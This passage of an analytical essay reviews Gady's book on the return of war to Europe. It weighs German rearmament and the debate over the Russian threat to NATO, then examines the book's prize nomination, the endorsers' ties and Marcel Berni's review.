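Progress on ammunition is harder to judge from budgets. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts expanded industrial production as part of what it calls Germany's largest military modernisation in modern history, though this overlooks the country's rearmament in the 1930s. But a government can double its spending on shells and receive far fewer than twice as many if manufacturers raise their prices or have to wait for explosives, so the useful measures are monthly deliveries and how many days of fighting the stocks would cover.

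Exercises have become more realistic in at least one respect. Germany's Armoured Brigade 45 has trained in Lithuania, on ground it might have to defend. The head of the German army is still dissatisfied with the pace of the build-up and warns in *Der Feind wartet nicht auf unsere Fertigmeldung* that the enemy will not wait until Germany reports that it is ready.

The dates may explain why Gady is in a hurry. Schütz and his co-author Christian Mölling want Germany and NATO to be ready within the six to ten years that Russia might need to rebuild. If the intense fighting in Ukraine stopped at the end of 2026, that period would end between 2032 and 2036. The Bundeswehr's target is 2035, so it would be ready in time only if Russia took close to ten years to rebuild.

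Meanwhile, American support has become less certain. In 2026 Washington announced that it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, and possibly more. Garton Ash attributes the timing of the announcement, but not the withdrawal itself, to President Trump's anger at Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who had criticised the American war against Iran. The war also showed that the Middle East competes with Europe and Asia for American forces. Gady's 2024 assessment is out of date on money but still largely right on soldiers and endurance, because governments can approve budgets much faster than they can train brigades.

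### Is the Russian threat to NATO overstated?

All these preparations assume that Russia might attack a NATO country, which Skidelsky calls a false premise. He mainly criticises Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, whose call to prepare for a "high intensity, protracted war" closely resembles Gady's advice. He argues that if Russia does not intend to impose its will on Europe, there is no case for mobilising society against it.

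He doubts that dictatorships are naturally more expansionist than democracies, noting that Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States invaded Iraq, both citing threats to their security. He finds the balance-of-power argument, that any state may exploit a neighbour's weakness, more plausible. But he says Russia has rearmed by the same logic, after the West stripped it of its protective buffer in the 1990s. He thinks Russia should not have invaded Ukraine, and that the West should not have provoked it by promising Ukraine NATO membership. He recommends diplomacy and rules of coexistence.

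Wolfgang Richter, a German security analyst, reaches a similar conclusion by considering Russia's interests. In an October 2025 interview with Makroskop, *Wird Russland uns angreifen oder sind wir schon „im Krieg“, Herr Richter?*, he said it would be senseless for Moscow to test the West and risk another conflict that could threaten Russia's existence. He was also cautious about drawing conclusions from the drones that had entered Poland that September, since they carried no warheads and NATO had not reached a final assessment.

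Gady's first chapter contains a direct answer to Richter. Gady grants that Scholz and his advisers were not entirely wrong about Russia's interests in early 2022, but notes that Putin invaded Ukraine anyway. The invasion is a good reason not to rely on Moscow's calculations, but it cannot show that an attack on NATO is likely. The same reasoning would apply to any ruler with an army, so Gady needs evidence about what Putin wants.

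Gady's account of Putin's aims gives Skidelsky some support. Gady believes that Putin wants a new Slavic union of Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and northern Kazakhstan, none of which belongs to NATO. But he also thinks Putin wants buffer zones between Russia and the West. Skidelsky finds that motive fairly reassuring, and says that Stalin too wanted a buffer rather than the whole of Europe. However, Stalin's buffer included Poland and the Baltic states, which are now in NATO and would take little comfort from a defensive Russian motive.

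Timing explains part of the disagreement. Richter was talking about a Russia still at war in Ukraine, while Schütz and Mölling meant a Russia that has had years to recover, so both sides could be right. German officers see the danger as closer. In November 2026 Lieutenant General Alexander Sollfrank, who heads the Bundeswehr's operational command, warned that the threat was growing and that Germany was already a target for Russia, according to *Bundeswehr-General befürchtet russischen Angriff*. His job gives him access to intelligence that Skidelsky lacks, but also a reason to stress the danger.

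Max Mutschler, writing in the peace research journal *Wissenschaft & Frieden* (2026), describes another sceptical position, that NATO's existing forces can already largely deter an attack. People who distrust Putin can also hold this view, so arguments about Russian intentions do not refute it. It contradicts Gady's reading of the inventories, and which view is right depends on how much of NATO's strength is American. The sceptics have a strong case if NATO has full American support, while Gady's case is strongest if much of that support is committed in Asia.

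Skidelsky also objects that the British review confuses deterrence with war. He argues that in the Cold War, nuclear weapons and volunteer forces kept the peace while civilian life was largely undisturbed and governments tolerated large peace movements. In his view, preparing a whole society for war removes the line between war and peace, with no obvious end as long as dictatorships exist. The objection applies to Gady too, because endurance requires recruits, reservists and factories from civilian life. But Skidelsky generalises from Britain, which abolished conscription in 1960. West Germany drafted young men from 1957 until the end of the Cold War and still had one of Europe's largest peace movements. A society can prepare for a long war without silencing dissent, though Skidelsky is right that governments may be tempted to silence it.

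Gady and Skidelsky are closer on diplomacy than their conclusions suggest. Gady warns in his first chapter that economic sanctions often speed up a war instead of preventing it, so he accepts that Western pressure can provoke. In October 2026 he called for talks with Russia in a column that the Austrian newspaper Heute reported under the headline *Nur reden reicht bei Putin nicht*. He insisted that Europe negotiate from strength, arguing that Putin takes diplomacy seriously only from those who have it. Skidelsky would reply that Moscow thinks the same about the West. Arms control is one way out of this, since each side can keep enough forces to defend itself while limiting those needed for a surprise attack.

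## How the book was received

Gady's book has drawn little published criticism. Skidelsky was criticising a British government review, not the book. A prize jury praised Gady's book and well-known security experts recommended it, but each wrote only a few sentences. The only independent review found is by Marcel Berni, who liked the book but had reservations about its treatment of strategic culture and its advice to Germany.

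### The prize nomination

The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, a non-fiction award set up by a foundation of the German book trade association, nominated *The Return of War* for the 2025 prize. The winner was *Die Frau als Mensch*, a comic by Ulli Lust about women in early human history. Bastei Lübbe reports that Gady's book was also longlisted for the 2025 non-fiction prize of NDR, northern Germany's public broadcaster.

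The jury wrote that Gady dissects "with painful precision" the political misjudgements that brought war back to Europe. It credited him with answering crucial questions about how wars are fought today, including the role of AI and nuclear weapons. It also mentioned his scenarios for Europe, Germany's possible role as the continent's leading military power and his call for a strategic culture of deterrence. The jury argued that Germany urgently needs the book because it confronts the country with an unwelcome new global order.

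Most of these are reasons to read the book, but they are little evidence that Gady is right. The subject was certainly urgent in 2025, when Trump had just returned to office, though Gady could still be wrong about it.

The praise for Gady's answers on AI and nuclear weapons is surprising, because he gives both subjects little space. The sections with AI in their titles add up to about 16 of the book's roughly 350 pages, and Gady says that he covers nuclear warfare only briefly. His answers may still be good, but the jury doesn't say what they are. It also doesn't say whether Germany should want the leading role that Gady considers possible, or how Germany's neighbours might feel about it.

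### The endorsements

Bastei Lübbe printed four recommendations in the opening pages of the original edition:

- Bastian Giegerich, who heads the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, calls the book well founded and readable. He considers it a useful handbook for politicians that also helps the general public to understand war.
- Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it a fantastic read that combines the history, theory and practice of warfare.
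- Frank Sauer, a professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, recommends it to anyone who wants to read only one book on war. He praises its clear language and says that Gady explains and demystifies everything important "from Thucydides to the Terminator".
- Thomas Wiegold, a journalist who specialises in security policy, writes that Germans understandably find it harder than others to think about the return of war. He thinks Gady's American-Austrian perspective allows him to speak openly about things that are painful for them.

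The online shop Spartanat quotes two more endorsements. Carlo Masala, also a professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, calls the book a standard work. Florence Gaub, research director at NATO's defence college, finds it entertaining as well as informative and recommends it to readers who want to approach a difficult topic "objectively and calmly".

All six know the subject well, and their praise is good evidence that Gady writes clearly and covers a lot of ground, but none of them discusses a particular claim. Sauer comes closest to mentioning AI, with a joke about the Terminator. He has worked on autonomous weapons for years, so his opinion of the AI sections would be useful, but the quotation doesn't include one. Wiegold comes closest to discussing Germany's role, but he doesn't say which painful insights he means.

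Publishers choose which recommendations to print and have no reason to choose a doubtful one. Several of the endorsers also have ties to Gady or to each other. Kofman and Gady have written together about the war in Ukraine, including a 2024 article in *Survival*, the journal of Giegerich's institute. Masala, Sauer and Wiegold present the same podcast, *Sicherheitshalber*. Such ties are common in a small field and don't make the praise insincere, but they mean the six recommendations count for less than six independent reviews would.

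### Berni's review

Berni's three-page review appeared on 6 March 2025 in *stratos*, a journal of the Swiss armed forces. Berni teaches strategic studies at a military academy and has followed the fighting in Ukraine closely since the war began. He has no apparent connection with the publisher, but his job means he is not an outsider to military thinking.

Berni begins where Gady does, with a mortar attack in 2012 in the Afghan province of Paktia, at more than 2,400 metres. In the translated introduction, Gady describes hearing two explosions in the distance and someone shouting at him to put on his gear and run to the bunker. Until then, Gady had known such things only from books and films. Berni contrasts him with the armchair generals whom Clausewitz mocked for following operations from their rooms. He values the way Gady combines abstract theory with first-hand knowledge of how people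 fight.

Gady's visits to Ukraine deserve this praise more than his time in Afghanistan does, because the war in Ukraine is the kind the book is about. The insurgents in Afghanistan, armed with mortars, had little in common with the Russian army. But even the best observer at the front learns little about whether governments are becoming more likely to start wars, because they make those decisions in capitals.

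Berni expects some readers to misunderstand the book. He rejects the charge of warmongering, and also imagines critics accusing Gady of using gloomy forecasts to offer himself to desperate politicians as their saviour. He replies that Gady argues soberly and selflessly, and quotes Gady's promise to do everything he can to prevent future wars. That promise is weak evidence of Gady's motives, especially since he works as a military consultant. But he might profit from reform and can still be right that armed forces need it, so his forecasts should be judged on the evidence for them.

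Berni reviews the book favourably. Gady accuses Europe of a "Sleeping Beauty slumber" in security policy, and Berni takes up the image, recommending the book as a wake-up call rather than bedtime reading. He thinks Europeans will have to take its uncomfortable message to heart. Berni wrote after Trump's re-election, which he believed had further weakened America's security guarantees for Europe.

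#### Strategic culture

Berni's most serious criticism concerns strategic culture. He considers it a valuable way to explain how countries fight, but says Gady makes too little use of the extensive research on it. He also finds it rather odd that the section starts with a reference to the Duden, the standard German dictionary.

Berni doesn't name the research he finds missing, but a well-known dispute about "strategic culture" shows why it matters. The American political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term in 1977, in a study of Soviet thinking about nuclear war. In the 1990s Alastair Iain Johnston argued that scholars can use a country's ideas about force to explain its behaviour only if they separate the two. Colin Gray replied that ideas and behaviour are inseparable, because people always act within a culture.

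Germany's case shows the problem. If the only evidence that Germany has a culture of restraint is that it avoids using force, then that culture cannot explain why it avoids using force. The explanation also gives no hint of how to change the culture, which is what Gady wants to do. For that he needs to know whether the old habits persist because of the memory of the Nazi period, the constitution or simply long reliance on American protection. The remedy depends on the cause, because a government can replace American protection by spending money but cannot change the country's memory that way.

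Gady says in his introduction that the book is neither a scholarly treatise nor a complete study of modern warfare. Berni thinks Gady is right to lower expectations, given how much the book covers. The disclaimer is a good response to complaints about the lack of a chapter on submarines, but a weaker one to complaints about strategic culture, because a new strategic culture is one of Gady's main recommendations and the prize jury singled it out.

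#### The personal tone

Berni calls the book a very personal and partly anecdotal appeal, though he may mean this more as a description than a complaint. Giegerich praises the same quality, saying that personal experience enriches the book.

Chapter 1 is a good example of the book's style. As a boy in the Second World War, Gady's father saw "Christmas trees" in the sky, which were flares that the Germans used to find Allied bombers at night. He also rode on a rotating anti-aircraft gun behind the house as if it were a merry-go-round. A former Luftwaffe fighter pilot later gave Gady a book about Napoleon's invasion of Russia and told him that half a million men had been killed or frozen to death for one man's honour, and that anyone who goes to war for honour is an idiot.

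The pilot was arguing against war, but his example also supports Gady's claim that rulers do fight for honour. The father and both veterans agreed that war no longer makes economic sense, which leads Gady to Norman Angell, who had argued much the same before 1914. Within a few pages he moves on to Roman plunder and the British East India Company, which had a private army of 260,000 men in 1803. The book isn't scholarly, but Gady gives numbered references for many of his facts and figures, so readers can check them.

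In passages like this, Gady's anecdotes introduce an argument that has other support. They are less convincing when he generalises from them. For example, Ukrainian soldiers told him about foreign volunteers who fled from shellfire, but they may have remembered the volunteers who fled better than those who stayed.

#### The advice to Germany

In part three, Berni remarks, Gady suddenly writes in the style of a German policy adviser when he makes his recommendations for the Bundeswehr.

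The change of style is understandable, since Gady advises governments and armed forces for a living. But it fits awkwardly into a book meant to tell continental Europeans in general why they must learn to deal with war. The section on Germany's role takes up about two-fifths of part three, and the only other European country with its own section is Russia, as the enemy. Germany's weight in Europe is a reason for this emphasis, but Polish readers might reasonably want to know what Gady expects of Poland.

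Wiegold regards Gady's distance from Germany as an advantage, and he has a point. An Austrian with American experience can say things that German politicians avoid for fear of losing votes. Gady also doesn't have to persuade German voters to pay for a larger army or serve in it. His disclaimer doesn't help much here, because a government needs stronger evidence to decide its budget than general readers need to understand war better.

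#### What Berni leaves out

Berni briefly summarises Gady's argument about technology but doesn't assess it or mention AI. He objects to the style of Gady's advice but doesn't dispute his view of Germany's role. The studies that support or challenge Gady on drones and AI are about those subjects in general and don't assess his book.

The review can also mislead readers about how the book is organised. The book has seven chapters grouped into three parts, but Berni calls the parts "chapters". His "first chapter" covers Gady's first three, and his "second chapter" ends with Gady's fifth.

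More importantly, Berni confuses the nature of war with the character of warfare. He presents all of part two as an account of how warfare is changing, including politics, violence, dialectic and chance, which Gady considers part of the unchanging nature of war. Part two depends on this distinction, and someone who knew the book only from the review would miss it.

### Sales and other reviews

In jpc's listing, the subtitle of the 2026 paperback describes the book as a bestseller but doesn't name a bestseller list or a position on one. No ranking or sales figure has been found, even on Bastei Lübbe's rights page, which is meant to interest foreign publishers and mentions the prize nomination and the NDR longlist. The book probably sold well enough to justify an updated paperback.

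Other reviews may well exist, since German newspapers and broadcasters usually cover books nominated for the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis. But six endorsements and one friendly review don't establish a consensus among experts. The people most likely to disagree with Gady, such as peace researchers and sceptics about the Russian threat, have mostly aimed their published criticism at governments and generals.

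English-language reviews are unlikely, because no English edition seems to exist beyond the sample translation. Hurst's author page for Gady describes *The Return of War* as his latest book, which could give the impression that Hurst publishes it. Hurst publishes a different Gady book, about a war between the United States and China, and reviews of that book assess a different argument.

Press coverage of another Gady book, *Überfall: Wenn der Krieg zu uns kommt*, could cause similar confusion. In *Kriegsszenario in Österreich*, Geets (2026) interviewed Gady about the book for the Austrian magazine *profil*. It describes how a Russian war against NATO would affect neutral Austria. Gady expects Austria to be attacked simply because of its location, and thinks neutrality will do it more harm than good.
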